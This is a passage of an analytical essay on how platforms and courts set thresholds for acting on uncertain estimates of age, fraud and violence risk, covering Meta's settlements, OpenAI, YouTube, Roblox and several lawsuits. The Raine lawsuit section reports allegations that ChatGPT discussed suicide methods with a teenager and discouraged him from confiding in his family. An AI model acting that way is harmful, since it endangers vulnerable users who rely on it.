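According to PPC Land, the tests must measure performance by age, race, gender and disability. Tests of methods that use images must also vary conditions such as pose and lighting. A method can meet a 10% cap overall and still do much worse for some groups. For example, if it misses 6% of the teenagers in a group that makes up four-fifths of the test and 26% of those in the remaining fifth, it misses 10% overall.

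Under the judgment, Meta is presumed to have complied if it uses a certified commercial method, follows the vendor's specifications, doesn't undermine the method and gives the tester complete information. If Meta uses its own method, it loses this presumption and takes on a duty of continuous oversight, but gets looser caps at first. The presumption gives Meta a reason to buy a method whose threshold its advertising staff can't easily adjust, although a vendor that wants to keep Meta as a customer isn't fully impartial either.

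The auditor will receive yearly data on how well the soft-matching models work, and will tell the states whether Meta's removal target for under-13s is reasonable. It can also recommend how far Meta should rely on Apple's and Google's signals, but Meta doesn't have to follow that advice. The California Attorney General says the auditor has "expansive access" to information and the right to take concerns to the states. This is a large improvement, because regulators previously had to ask a company whether it had an under-13 model and rely on it to answer truthfully.

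The annual tests and the audit don't automatically reveal whether another part of Meta has better evidence of a user's age. For example, a certified face scan might classify a user as an adult when an advertising model has put the same user in an audience of mostly fifteen-year-olds. Meta must demand a further check if the user's conduct suggests they are a teenager, but PPC Land doesn't report any rule that counts an advertising model's output as a reason for that check. The auditor could find these cases by comparing the face scan results with the advertising model's results.

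Information can flow more freely in the other direction. The judgment restricts how Meta may use data it collects only for checking age, but PPC Land reports that these restrictions don't cover the stated age or the final "teen or adult" result. The advertising system may therefore use the same result as the safety system. That is desirable here, because an advertising system without the result could keep treating a known teenager as an adult.

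### New Mexico's simpler rule

New Mexico sued Meta separately and won a judgment three weeks before the other states settled. Under the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), if Meta believes a user is under 13 or under 18 but can't estimate a precise age, it must treat the user as under that age until the user proves otherwise.

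The order makes Meta's own estimate govern unless the user proves their age. It also requires Meta to search profiles, images, posts and comments for admissions that contradict the stated age. If Meta's systems predict that a user is under 13, Meta must ask for proof of age and mark the account for deletion if the user doesn't supply it within 30 days. Users can appeal.

The order doesn't specify how confident Meta must be before it "believes" something, and it sets no limit on either kind of error. For the example account, Meta could say it believes the user is a minor because one model gives 60%, or that it doesn't because the other gives 20%. As in Nebraska, a company could reduce its duties by raising a threshold.

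The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered measures that Meta had proposed, but called them "far from ideal or sufficient". He thought that Meta could easily determine the age of most users near 18, who tend to have identification and a history of purchases, but that this was far harder for users near 13. He also concluded that the federal children's privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to request personal data from children or track them, even to check their age, and made it harder for Meta to train a model to recognise them. The multistate judgment is more permissive about training and lets Meta keep data from under-13s to develop its detection model.

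He was also concerned that only one company was before him, and predicted that strict checks on Facebook and Instagram alone would send users to other platforms. Meta makes the same argument in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), which urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the settlement's measures because teenagers who meet restrictions on one app move to another. The multistate judgment addresses this by tightening Meta's time limits if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all become bound by equivalent ones and by age checks for 13-to-17-year-olds that are at least as restrictive as Meta's.

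New Mexico had also asked for a child safety monitor, but the judge refused. He compared Meta to a polluting factory and wrote that a monitor would usually measure the pollution and report whether it was within satisfactory levels, but the state wanted this one to decide what those levels were. The multistate caps set the kind of level he found missing. Without a monitor, New Mexico will rely on reports that Meta itself must file twice a year for five years.

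On age estimation, the multistate judgment is clearly more demanding than New Mexico's, because an outsider can test whether Meta has met it. Gioino (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, thinks the multistate deal doesn't go as far as what his state had already won, which may be true of other protections. New Mexico's order may also take longer to have any effect, because Meta said it would appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026), and the order's five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

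### YouTube, ChatGPT and Roblox

YouTube and OpenAI chose their own rules for resolving conflicts over age, and no comparable order governs their age models. YouTube treats a user as under 18 if its model estimates that they are, even if the user gave an adult birth date. An adult whom the model misjudges can overrule it by proving their age with an ID, a selfie or a credit card.

The same estimate also switches off personalised advertising, so YouTube's safeguards and advertising system both use it. This differs considerably from the practice the FTC described in 2019. But the shared estimate may not reflect all the company's evidence. If the advertising system infers from someone's browsing that they are probably a teenager, YouTube's safeguards benefit only if that inference also reaches the age model.

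Judging age by what people watch works better for some households than others. A platform may mistake a father for a child because his children watch cartoons on his account, or a teenager for an adult because she mostly watches the news with her parents. Turning off personalised ads does the father little harm. Blocking age-restricted videos is more annoying, but he can undo it by proving his age once.

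When OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026, it said that ChatGPT would default to the safer experience if it wasn't confident of someone's age or had incomplete information. Adults can restore full access by confirming their age with a selfie or an ID. For a user who says they are 21, this resembles a rule under which the most protective estimate governs, with a low threshold, because uncertainty alone can trigger the protections.

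OpenAI's announcement didn't say what probability counts as "not confident", and how cautious the policy is in practice depends on that number. If the company needs to be 90% sure that a user is an adult, it will protect the example account on either model's estimate, but if it needs to be only 75% sure, the 20% estimate won't trigger the protections. A company can therefore promise to err on the side of safety and still decide privately how often it does so.

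OpenAI also announced that month that ChatGPT wouldn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be under 18. It uses the same age prediction for safety and advertising, which removes the easiest way for a company to profit from holding two inconsistent ages for one user. On plans that carry ads, OpenAI loses advertising revenue whenever the model mistakes an adult for a minor. The company therefore has a reason to correct these mistakes quickly, but also to set the threshold for classifying a user as a minor higher than its safety staff would like.

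*ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI began automatically enrolling every user it can detect as under 18 in a separate version of ChatGPT, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings. AFP reports that OpenAI delayed age prediction by months in the European Union, where the law tightly restricts tracking minors. During the delay, the same conversation could have led to different treatment in Paris and Chicago.

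Protections can fail even when the system has the user's age right. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester for the advocacy group Common Sense Media who posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent. She told ChatGPT that she had cut herself and wanted to cut deeper. OpenAI had promised to alert parents when a child might be in serious danger, but none of the testers' conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder triggered an alert, even after an hour. Some other safeguards worked. Because the account was linked to a parent, the user's age was not in dispute, and a better age model would not have prevented these failures.

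Roblox, a gaming platform that accepts children under 13, estimates age only for players who want to chat with others. Ortutay reports that these players must take a video selfie, but anyone can play without one. For chat, the face scan therefore takes priority over the player's stated birthday. Declining the scan has fairly little effect on people who mainly want to play. The scan's stated purpose is chat safety, and it is unclear whether Roblox also uses the result for advertising.

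Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, has said that the estimates are typically within one or two years for people aged 5 to 25. That is accurate enough to separate most eight-year-olds from most adults, which is probably the most important distinction on a platform with so many young children. But it is too imprecise to separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, as in the earlier example of a scan with an average error of a year and a half.

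### How accurate are the models?

Neither an average error in years, like Kaufman's, nor a company's claim that it has removed more accounts shows how many minors a system misses. More useful figures would be the share of minors missed and the share of adults wrongly restricted, both at the threshold the company uses, with separate figures for people near the age limit. The tests under the Meta judgment will show the share of 13-to-17-year-olds missed, if they cover teenagers who lie about their age as well as those who don't.

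Some of the clues these models use are weak. Ortutay mentions that Meta looks at when people log in, since someone who is offline during school hours is likely to be of school age. But many adults can't use their phones at work. Suppose 80% of teenagers and 40% of adults are usually offline during those hours. The clue then doubles the odds that a user is a teenager. For an account with a stated adult age, where the base rate of teenagers is 10%, that raises the probability to about 18%. A model has to combine many such clues, and they may share causes. For example, a student nurse could look seventeen because she is offline all day, follows her former classmates and gets birthday messages from them.

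Meta's new limits could also distort this evidence. Teenagers' accounts will get no ordinary notifications during school hours, no access to most features after midnight and no more than two hours of use a day by default. If Meta mistakes an adult for a teenager, these limits will make the adult's activity look more like a teenager's. When a model later reassesses the account, Meta could mistake the effects of its own limits for evidence that the first estimate was right. Meta can avoid this by ignoring behaviour that the limits affect, or by relying on activity from before they began.

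Chen and colleagues reported high accuracies for language models that infer age from conversation, but they tested them on conversations that language models had written while playing users of different ages. A model asked to write as a fifteen-year-old will tend to mention homework and parents, whereas a real fifteen-year-old who wants the adult version of a chatbot has a reason to avoid those subjects and may just ask for something that gives no sign of age, such as help with a spreadsheet.

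Accuracy would also fall if teenagers learned which subjects to avoid. AFP reports that eight months after Australia banned under-16s from social networks, teenagers' use had returned almost to its earlier level because many hid their location with virtual private networks. If a model is tested on teenagers who aren't trying to evade it, the results will overstate how accurate it is once its estimates determine what they can do.

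## Does the same answer hold for intent and risk?

A company can use the threshold formula for fraud or suicide as well as for age, but the probabilities that go into it are much less reliable. A person's age changes slowly and in one direction, and an ID card can prove it. Intentions can change within minutes, no document proves them, and people who mean harm have reason to hide them. The company often never learns whether its estimate was right.

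### Estimates that are hard to check

Suppose a model estimates that each of 1,000 users has a 5% chance of attempting suicide in the next month. If the model is calibrated and the company does nothing, about 50 of them will. If the company shows all 1,000 a helpline and this prevents 20 attempts, about 30 will, and the 5% estimate will look too high. Retraining the model on those results would lower its estimate for such users to about 3%. If the company shows the helpline only to users with estimates above 4%, the next 1,000 users like them won't see it.

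A company could avoid this by withholding the safeguard from a random sample of users and seeing what happens. It might reasonably do that with slightly suspicious advertisers, but not with people who may be suicidal. It could also compare the model's judgments with those of clinicians on a sample of conversations, although clinicians can be wrong too.

Checking estimates of rare events also requires very large samples. To confirm that a 0.1% estimate is accurate to within 0.05 percentage points, a company would need to know what happened to about 15,000 people with that score. The company will probably hear about an attack that makes the news, but not about a plan that someone quietly gave up.

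Old estimates are a bigger problem for intent and risk than for age, because someone who is over 18 stays over 18 but can become at risk or stop being at risk. Two components that assess the same user's risk an hour apart can therefore disagree and both be right.

A user's own account of their intentions is evidence, but it takes no effort to give. Suppose someone asking about poisons says they are writing a detective novel, and suppose harmless users are twice as likely to say this as dangerous ones. The explanation then halves the odds that the user is dangerous. This lowers the probability from 0.2% to 0.1% for a stranger, and from 60% to 43% for a user whose earlier messages had already raised suspicion. A product that relies on the explanation alone ignores the evidence in those earlier messages.

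### Meta's 95% rule for fraud

The best-documented threshold for intent comes from advertising. A November 2025 story by Jeff Horwitz, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describes internal Meta documents. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its automated systems predict fraud with at least 95% certainty, and it charges likely scammers below that threshold more for their ads. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view", but the story quotes no denial of the 95% figure.

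If the only alternative to a ban were to do nothing, the formula would give a 95% threshold only if Meta considered a wrongful ban 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster (F / (F + M) = 0.95, so F = 19M). If the model is calibrated, 90 of every 100 advertisers with a score of 90% are fraudsters. Under a 95% threshold, all 90 would keep advertising so that the 10 honest ones aren't banned.

A wrongful ban could put a shop that finds most of its customers on Facebook out of business. But one fraudster can have thousands of victims. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had brought Meta $67 million a month in advertising revenue. The people behind them presumably took more than that from their victims, or they would have stopped paying for the ads.

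A missed fraudster harms the victims, while a wrongful ban mostly harms the honest advertiser. Meta loses revenue from every ban. If Meta counts only the harm to other people, and the two errors do equal harm, the threshold should be 50%. If it also counts its lost revenue, and values it at 90% of the harm from either error, the threshold rises to 95%. So Meta could have arrived at 95% without anyone there believing that honest advertisers matter 19 times as much as victims. Reuters doesn't report how Meta chose the number.

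The documents do show Meta considering revenue in other decisions. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

A revenue limit is a poor way to protect honest advertisers. The manager in charge noted that it covered both scam ads and "benign" ones blocked by mistake, so catching more fraud would use up the allowance faster. Another document put Meta's revenue from "higher risk" scam ads at about $7 billion a year. If no other ads took their place, the team could remove only about 4% of these before reaching the limit, even with a model that never made a mistake. In practice, other advertisers would buy some of the space. Meta also estimated that scams and other prohibited ads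 had brought in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, and it planned to lower that share to 7.3% within a year. Such a large cut is hard to reconcile with a strict 0.15% limit and fits Stone's reply. (He also called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive".)

Meta's strike rules were lenient too. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed active. If an advertiser starts with a 10% chance of being a fraudster and each flag independently triples the odds, five flags raise that chance above 95%. Large advertisers run more ads, so they attract more mistaken flags. An agency with 100,000 harmless ads would collect 500 strikes if the system wrongly flagged one ad in 200. This justifies considering the share of an advertiser's ads that the system flags, but not how much the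 advertiser spends.

It also matters what the 95% refers to. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". If a model is trained on labels based on those rules, a seller of fake tickets can get a low score even though the model is calibrated.

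The documents also describe a conflict over users. People who click on scam ads tend to see more of them, because the personalisation system treats a click as a sign of interest. A fraud team could treat the same click as a sign that the person needs protection.

Better estimates wouldn't have solved everything. According to a second Reuters story, scams and other banned content brought in 19% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue before a team cut that share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then asked the team to pause and later disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

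### When a milder step is available

Advertisers on Meta compete in auctions, and Meta charges suspected scammers higher prices, which it calls "penalty bids", making it harder for them to win. Stone said that in tests, scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly. Meta earns more from each scam ad that still wins, but according to the documents, this was expected to offset only some of the lost revenue.

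Penalty bids complicate the 19-to-1 calculation, because a company that can charge more should ban someone only if a ban is better than the higher price. Suppose the higher price does an honest advertiser a fraction a of the harm of a ban, and leaves a fraction b of the harm a fraudster would otherwise do. Replacing the penalty with a ban costs an honest advertiser a further (1 − a) × F and prevents a further b × M of harm from a fraudster. The company should therefore ban above

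(1 − a)F / ((1 − a)F + bM),

and by the same reasoning should penalise above aF / (aF + (1 − b)M). The table assumes that a wrongful ban and a missed fraudster are equally bad, and that the penalty does an honest advertiser 5% of the harm of a ban.

| Share of a fraudster's harm that remains after the penalty | Penalise above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 9% | 66% |
| 90% | 33% | 51% |

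So a 95% threshold for bans could be right even if the two errors are equally bad, as long as higher prices prevent 95% of the harm. Stone gave no figure for the "decline in scam reports", so there is no public evidence that higher prices prevent that much. Holding a suspected scammer's ads until the advertiser proves its identity would probably prevent more harm and only slightly inconvenience honest businesses.

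### What ChatGPT's safety classifier flagged

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image for self-harm and flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16.

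The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems still never stopped a conversation, and that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal (2025). It also cited suicidal thoughts that Raine had described having for several years before he used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context. Families were still pursuing such suits in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), so the family's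 account remains an allegation.

Both sides' numbers could be correct. ChatGPT may have recommended help more than 100 times, while even the highest score triggered nothing stronger. If so, the classifier's estimate wasn't the main problem, because the system had no stronger response for it to trigger.

The family's lawyers blame OpenAI's wish to keep users engaged. They say that in May 2024 the company dropped its rule that ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm, and instead instructed it to let users "feel heard and understood" and not to end the conversation. Such an instruction could also protect users, since abruptly ending the chat could leave a suicidal person alone at the worst moment. That is a reason to keep talking, but it doesn't justify discussing methods.

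The last image Raine uploaded, which showed his preparations, allegedly scored 0%. An image that looks harmless by itself can be alarming after months of messages about suicide. A safeguard based on the newest score would have loosened just when he was in most danger. A low score for one image should barely change the estimate of the person's risk, unless the image is evidence that they are safe.

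Edelson PC also cites OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o, the model Raine used. It scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but only 73.5% in longer conversations. The longer tests may have been harder in other ways, but a company can't assume that an error rate measured on single messages applies to months of chat. According to the complaint, OpenAI's documentation also gives up to 99.8% accuracy for detecting self-harm content. That figure isn't enough either, because a classifier that never flags anything is 99.8% accurate if 0.2% of messages concern self-harm.

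### The account OpenAI banned but didn't report

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot her mother and stepbrother at home and then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school, according to police. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. After the attack, the company discovered that she had used a second account.

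British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the suit says that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The suit relies on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026) stresses that every claim is untested and that no court has applied such a duty to warn to an AI company. O'Leary's letter mentions no disagreement, but it gives only the company's final decision.

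Outsiders can't yet judge whether that decision was reasonable. The province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

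If the safety staff and the leaders did disagree, they may still have agreed about how dangerous she was. All of them apparently thought the evidence was strong enough for a ban. The dispute would then have been about how much more certain OpenAI should be before it calls the police.

Requiring an "imminent" threat before calling the police makes sense only if the company keeps monitoring the user. The police don't need to hear about every angry teenager, but someone who isn't planning an attack this week may plan one in six months. A ban ends the conversations that would show such a change, unless the company finds the person's next account. The decision not to call the police therefore depended on an estimate from June that nobody could update.

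O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, so that a user need not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported, and that it would now report the same account. But that claim was made with hindsight. To evaluate the new criteria, we would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI would report to the police under them, and how many of those users were harmless.

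M should include only the harm a report would prevent. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless report, and a report would always prevent the attack, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the formula seems to favour reporting a great many people. If the police could stop only one attack in five, M falls to 200 and the threshold rises to about 0.5%. Needless reports also become more harmful as they accumulate, because police who receive thousands of them will investigate each less carefully.

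A report can seriously harm the person it concerns. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which informed Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved his son if he is guilty, but if he is innocent, this false alarm was far worse for him than a visit from a police officer would have been.

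### Matching the step to the estimate

A company has options between ignoring someone and calling the police. In a graded response, a low threshold triggers a mild step, such as a question or a helpline number, and higher thresholds trigger more severe steps. OpenAI has described several such steps, mainly in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The first two in the table come from an October 2026 post that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises.

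| Step | What leads to it |
|---|---|
| More cautious answers | Warning signs of violence in recent chats |
| Ending the chat (planned) | Signs that the user is fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone |
| Human review | An automated flag |
| Ban | A reviewer's finding that the user seriously broke the rules |
| Alert to a parent | Possible signs of acute distress on a teenager's linked account |
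| Report to the police | An imminent and credible risk to other people |

OpenAI gives no probabilities for these steps. Suppose a company shows a helpline above 1%, sends a conversation to a human reviewer above 10% and calls the police above 50%. If its classifier gives 30% and its chat model gives 2%, the company would show the helpline and not call the police whichever estimate it used. The disagreement affects only whether to send the conversation to a reviewer, and the company can send it because a reviewer's job is to settle such doubts.

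Asking the user a question is often the best first step because it takes little effort and produces new evidence. A chat model can ask someone whether they are thinking about suicide. An honest "yes" is strong evidence, but a "no" is weaker because people conceal such thoughts. Age is different because users can easily claim to be either adults or minors, but the company can later demand an ID.

The steps don't rank from mild to severe in the same order for every danger. Ending a chat takes a tool away from someone planning an attack, but it may take away the only conversation a suicidal person is having. Calling the police also raises different concerns when only the user is in danger. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that it didn't report self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It introduced parental alerts that autumn, but testers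 later found that they didn't always work.

Estimates of two protected facts can also combine. OpenAI said in October 2026 it was working to apply its stricter limits on information that could be misused to anyone it predicts is under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent. The age estimate would then remove the need for evidence of violent intent. The Tumbler Ridge shooter was 18 at the time of the attack, so she was 17 or 18 when OpenAI banned her. Oregon's attorney general alleges in another suit that weak age checks and parental controls contributed to the shooting, according to EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026).

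Risk can fall as well as rise, so protections should eventually end, but not after a single low score. A company could start sending a user's chats to reviewers when their estimated risk reaches 10% and stop only after the estimate has stayed below 3% for two weeks. With a single threshold of 10%, someone whose estimate moves between 9% and 11% could gain and lose protection several times a day.

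### Human reviewers and appeals

In OpenAI's process, automated systems flag conversations and trained staff then read them in context. Reviewers can recognize a joke or a line from a novel that a classifier has wrongly flagged. But if users get protection only when the classifier flags a conversation and a reviewer confirms the danger, the process works like the two-out-of-two rule for sensors, which misses more real cases than either sensor would alone.

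Suppose 100 of a million users are planning serious violence. The classifier flags 80 of them and 0.1% of everyone else, about 1,000 people. Reviewers then escalate 80% of the flagged users who are dangerous and 5% of those who aren't, leaving 64 dangerous users and 50 harmless ones. The review removes 950 false alarms but misses 16 more dangerous users, which is probably worthwhile if the next step is a call to the police.

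If company leaders must also approve each report, and they judge as well as the reviewers do, about 51 dangerous users and 2 or 3 harmless ones remain. This last stage spares about 47 harmless people but misses 13 more dangerous ones. It is an improvement only if a needless report is more than a quarter as bad as failing to report someone who is planning an attack, and few people would say that it is. (The calculation assumes that each stage makes its mistakes independently. If everyone misses the same people, the extra stages miss fewer new ones.)

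A reviewer can also remove a protection. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep blocking the account of a man who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The former girlfriend alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. Some automated bans are wrong and need human correction, but a company could require a second reviewer before restoring an account that its system has linked to mass violence.

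Successful appeals give a company some evidence of its false alarms, but they undercount them. Suppose it bans 1,000 accounts and 40 users win an appeal. If half of the people it wrongly banned appealed, and reviewers recognised 80% of those mistakes, the company wrongly banned about 100 people. Appeals don't help the company find missed cases, since a fraudster who is still advertising has no ban to appeal. To find those, it has to investigate a random sample of the accounts its system didn't ban.

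Reports from other users can reveal missed cases, if someone reads them. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Meta's goal was to reduce that share to no more than 75%. If a company labels rejected reports "no fraud" and trains its model on those labels, the model will learn to overlook the same scammers.

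Companies mostly publish counts of the actions they take. Meta said in November 2025 that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising that year, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Reports can fall because there are fewer scams or because people have given up reporting them. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company gave no comparison with earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

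OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work, but hasn't committed to publishing error rates. It could ask the police what they found after each referral and publish the share of referrals they considered justified. Missed attacks are harder to count, but OpenAI could check whether people later charged with serious violence had used ChatGPT, and whether its systems had flagged them.

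## What goes wrong if the most cautious estimate always governs?

Utah's lowest-category rule and the Meta judgment's definition of a teenager both apply a most-protective-wins rule, in which one protective estimate is enough to decide the outcome. The rule is simple and hard to cheat. But a company that applied it to every decision would restrict a great many adults, and would sometimes help an adult who wants to get close to children.

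### The case for the rule

Australia has barred under-16s from major social media platforms since December 2025. *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, describes platforms that prompted children to try an age check even after they had declared an age under 16. Children could also repeat the same check until it gave a result of 16 or over. If the most cautious estimate always governed, repeating the check would not have helped them, because their declared age would have overridden any result of 16 or over.

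Gioino reports that children have also drawn facial hair on themselves to fool face scans. Fooling the scan would be enough if the highest age estimate governed, but when the most protective estimate governs, the child must fool every component. A drawn-on moustache wouldn't affect the estimate of a model that reads posts.

A company can follow the rule without knowing which of its models is better, and an inspector can test compliance by looking for estimates the company ignored. When a protection barely inconveniences adults, as with a bedtime reminder, the extra false alarms hardly matter. A company may think even a greater burden on adults is justified. OpenAI called its age checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

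### False alarms add up

As with sensors that can each shut down a plant, every added component is another chance for a false alarm.

This mostly affects young adults. Rescorla and Cooper's (2025) comments on New York's draft rules, *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, include figures on how often three methods fail to recognise people in their late teens and twenties as adults.

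| Method | Adults it fails to recognise |
|---|---|
| Face scan | 53% of 18-year-olds, 32% of 20-year-olds, none aged 22 or over |
| Search of records linked to an email address | 11% to 25%, depending on age and sex |
| Government ID | 15% of people aged 18–19 and about 5% of those aged 20–29, who have no valid photo ID |

Suppose an 18-year-old woman tries all three methods, the email figure for women aged 18 to 24 (18%) applies to her, and the failures are independent. If the system treats her as a minor when any method fails, she has a 67% chance of getting a minor's restrictions. With the same three methods, that chance falls to about 1.4% if one success is enough for the system to treat her as an adult.

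Rescorla and Cooper recommend something close to the second rule. A service would offer another method to anyone the first one rejects, and the state would cap the share of adults who fail all of them. New York's attorney general had argued that the cap was unnecessary because platforms want adults to get through. Rescorla and Cooper reply that each extra method costs money and adds complexity, so a platform may find it cheaper to leave some adults out. Their approach also gives minors more chances to pass, so they would keep a strict limit on how many minors each method may pass. If each method wrongly passes 5% of sixteen-year-olds, about 14% will pass at least one of three.

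Some groups face more false alarms than others. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group that opposes broad age-verification mandates, wrote in 2025 that facial age estimation is more likely to misclassify people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people whose disabilities affect their appearance. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* summarises her argument. Adding components can widen these gaps. Suppose three components each wrongly flag 5% of adults in one group and 10% in another. If their errors are independent and one flag is enough to restrict a user, the system wrongly restricts about 14% of adults in the first group and 27% in the second.

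Many press reports describe adults stuck in a teenager's version of a service, but they give no rates. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) says only that YouTube's model wrongly caught "countless" adult accounts. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many adults are bothered more by handing over additional personal data to disprove a chatbot's guess than by the extra click.

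Users wrongly judged to be underage have reason to worry about submitting ID to appeal. Discord, a chat platform, said in October 2025 that a breach at one of its vendors may have exposed government-ID photos of roughly 70,000 users. According to ComplexDiscovery, the vendor had used the photos to review appeals about age, so the people at risk were those who had tried to correct a mistake.

An appeal can be less risky than that. ChatGPT users prove their age to an outside company, Persona, which deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and, according to OpenAI, passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. Otherwise, an adult could prove their age and lose access again at the next prediction. If a model wrongly flagged another 2% of adults each year, about 10% would be flagged within five years. But the checked age then overrides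 any later evidence, so a teenager who gets an older friend to take the check once may never face another.

Some users can't count on a clear way to appeal. Ruchica S reports in *Instagram’s AI Thinks You’re a Teen. How Do You Prove It Wrong?* that Meta is expanding Instagram's age checks worldwide and that some details remain unclear for users in India.

Choosing the highest probability can also overstate how many users are minors. If 10% of accounts belong to minors, a calibrated model's scores average 10%. If a company has two such models and takes the higher score for each account, the average will be above 10% unless the models always agree. If the company has already set a low threshold because missing a minor is serious, taking the higher score counts that seriousness twice.

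The best solution is to make the estimate as accurate as possible and set a cautious threshold for acting on it. Each component can lower a combined estimate as well as raise it, so false alarms needn't grow with the number of components. Combining can also protect people whom the most-protective-wins rule misses. For the example account, the two models' evidence combines to 77% if it is independent. At a threshold of 70%, that would trigger protection, while the higher of the two scores, 60%, would not. But combining requires knowing how the models' errors are related. Until a company has measured that, acting on the higher score is a sensible stopgap for protections that users can easily reverse.

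### When the higher age is the cautious one

Suppose a man says he is 15 when he opens an account, but a model estimates that he is 38. Which estimate is more cautious depends on what the service is deciding.

| Decision | Cautious age |
|---|---|
| Whether to show him personalised ads | 15 |
| Whether to show him adult content | 15 |
| Whether to let him supervise a teenager's account as a parent | 15 |
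| Whether to let him message 14-year-olds he doesn't know | 38 |

If an adult pretends to be a teenager, a rule that always uses the lowest age estimate gives him a teenager's access to other teenagers, which may be why he lied.

The Meta judgment has this weakness if Meta uses its definition of a "Teen User" to decide who may contact whom. A user who gives his age as 15 meets the definition whatever any model predicts. Meta's monitoring for mistaken age checks doesn't help, because the clause that EFF reproduces covers only users who are probably younger than the check found. An adult who wants to be classed as a Teen User can also get that result by declining the further check when Meta suspects he is a teenager.

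The definition mainly determines who gets time limits and content filters, and it is broadly right for that purpose. The judgment also limits contact from suspicious adults. Meta could still catch the man who says he is 15 if it identifies these adults by behaviour, such as messaging dozens of young strangers, but not if the category covers only accounts that Meta classifies as adults'. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that he had hoped the settlement would include stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages.

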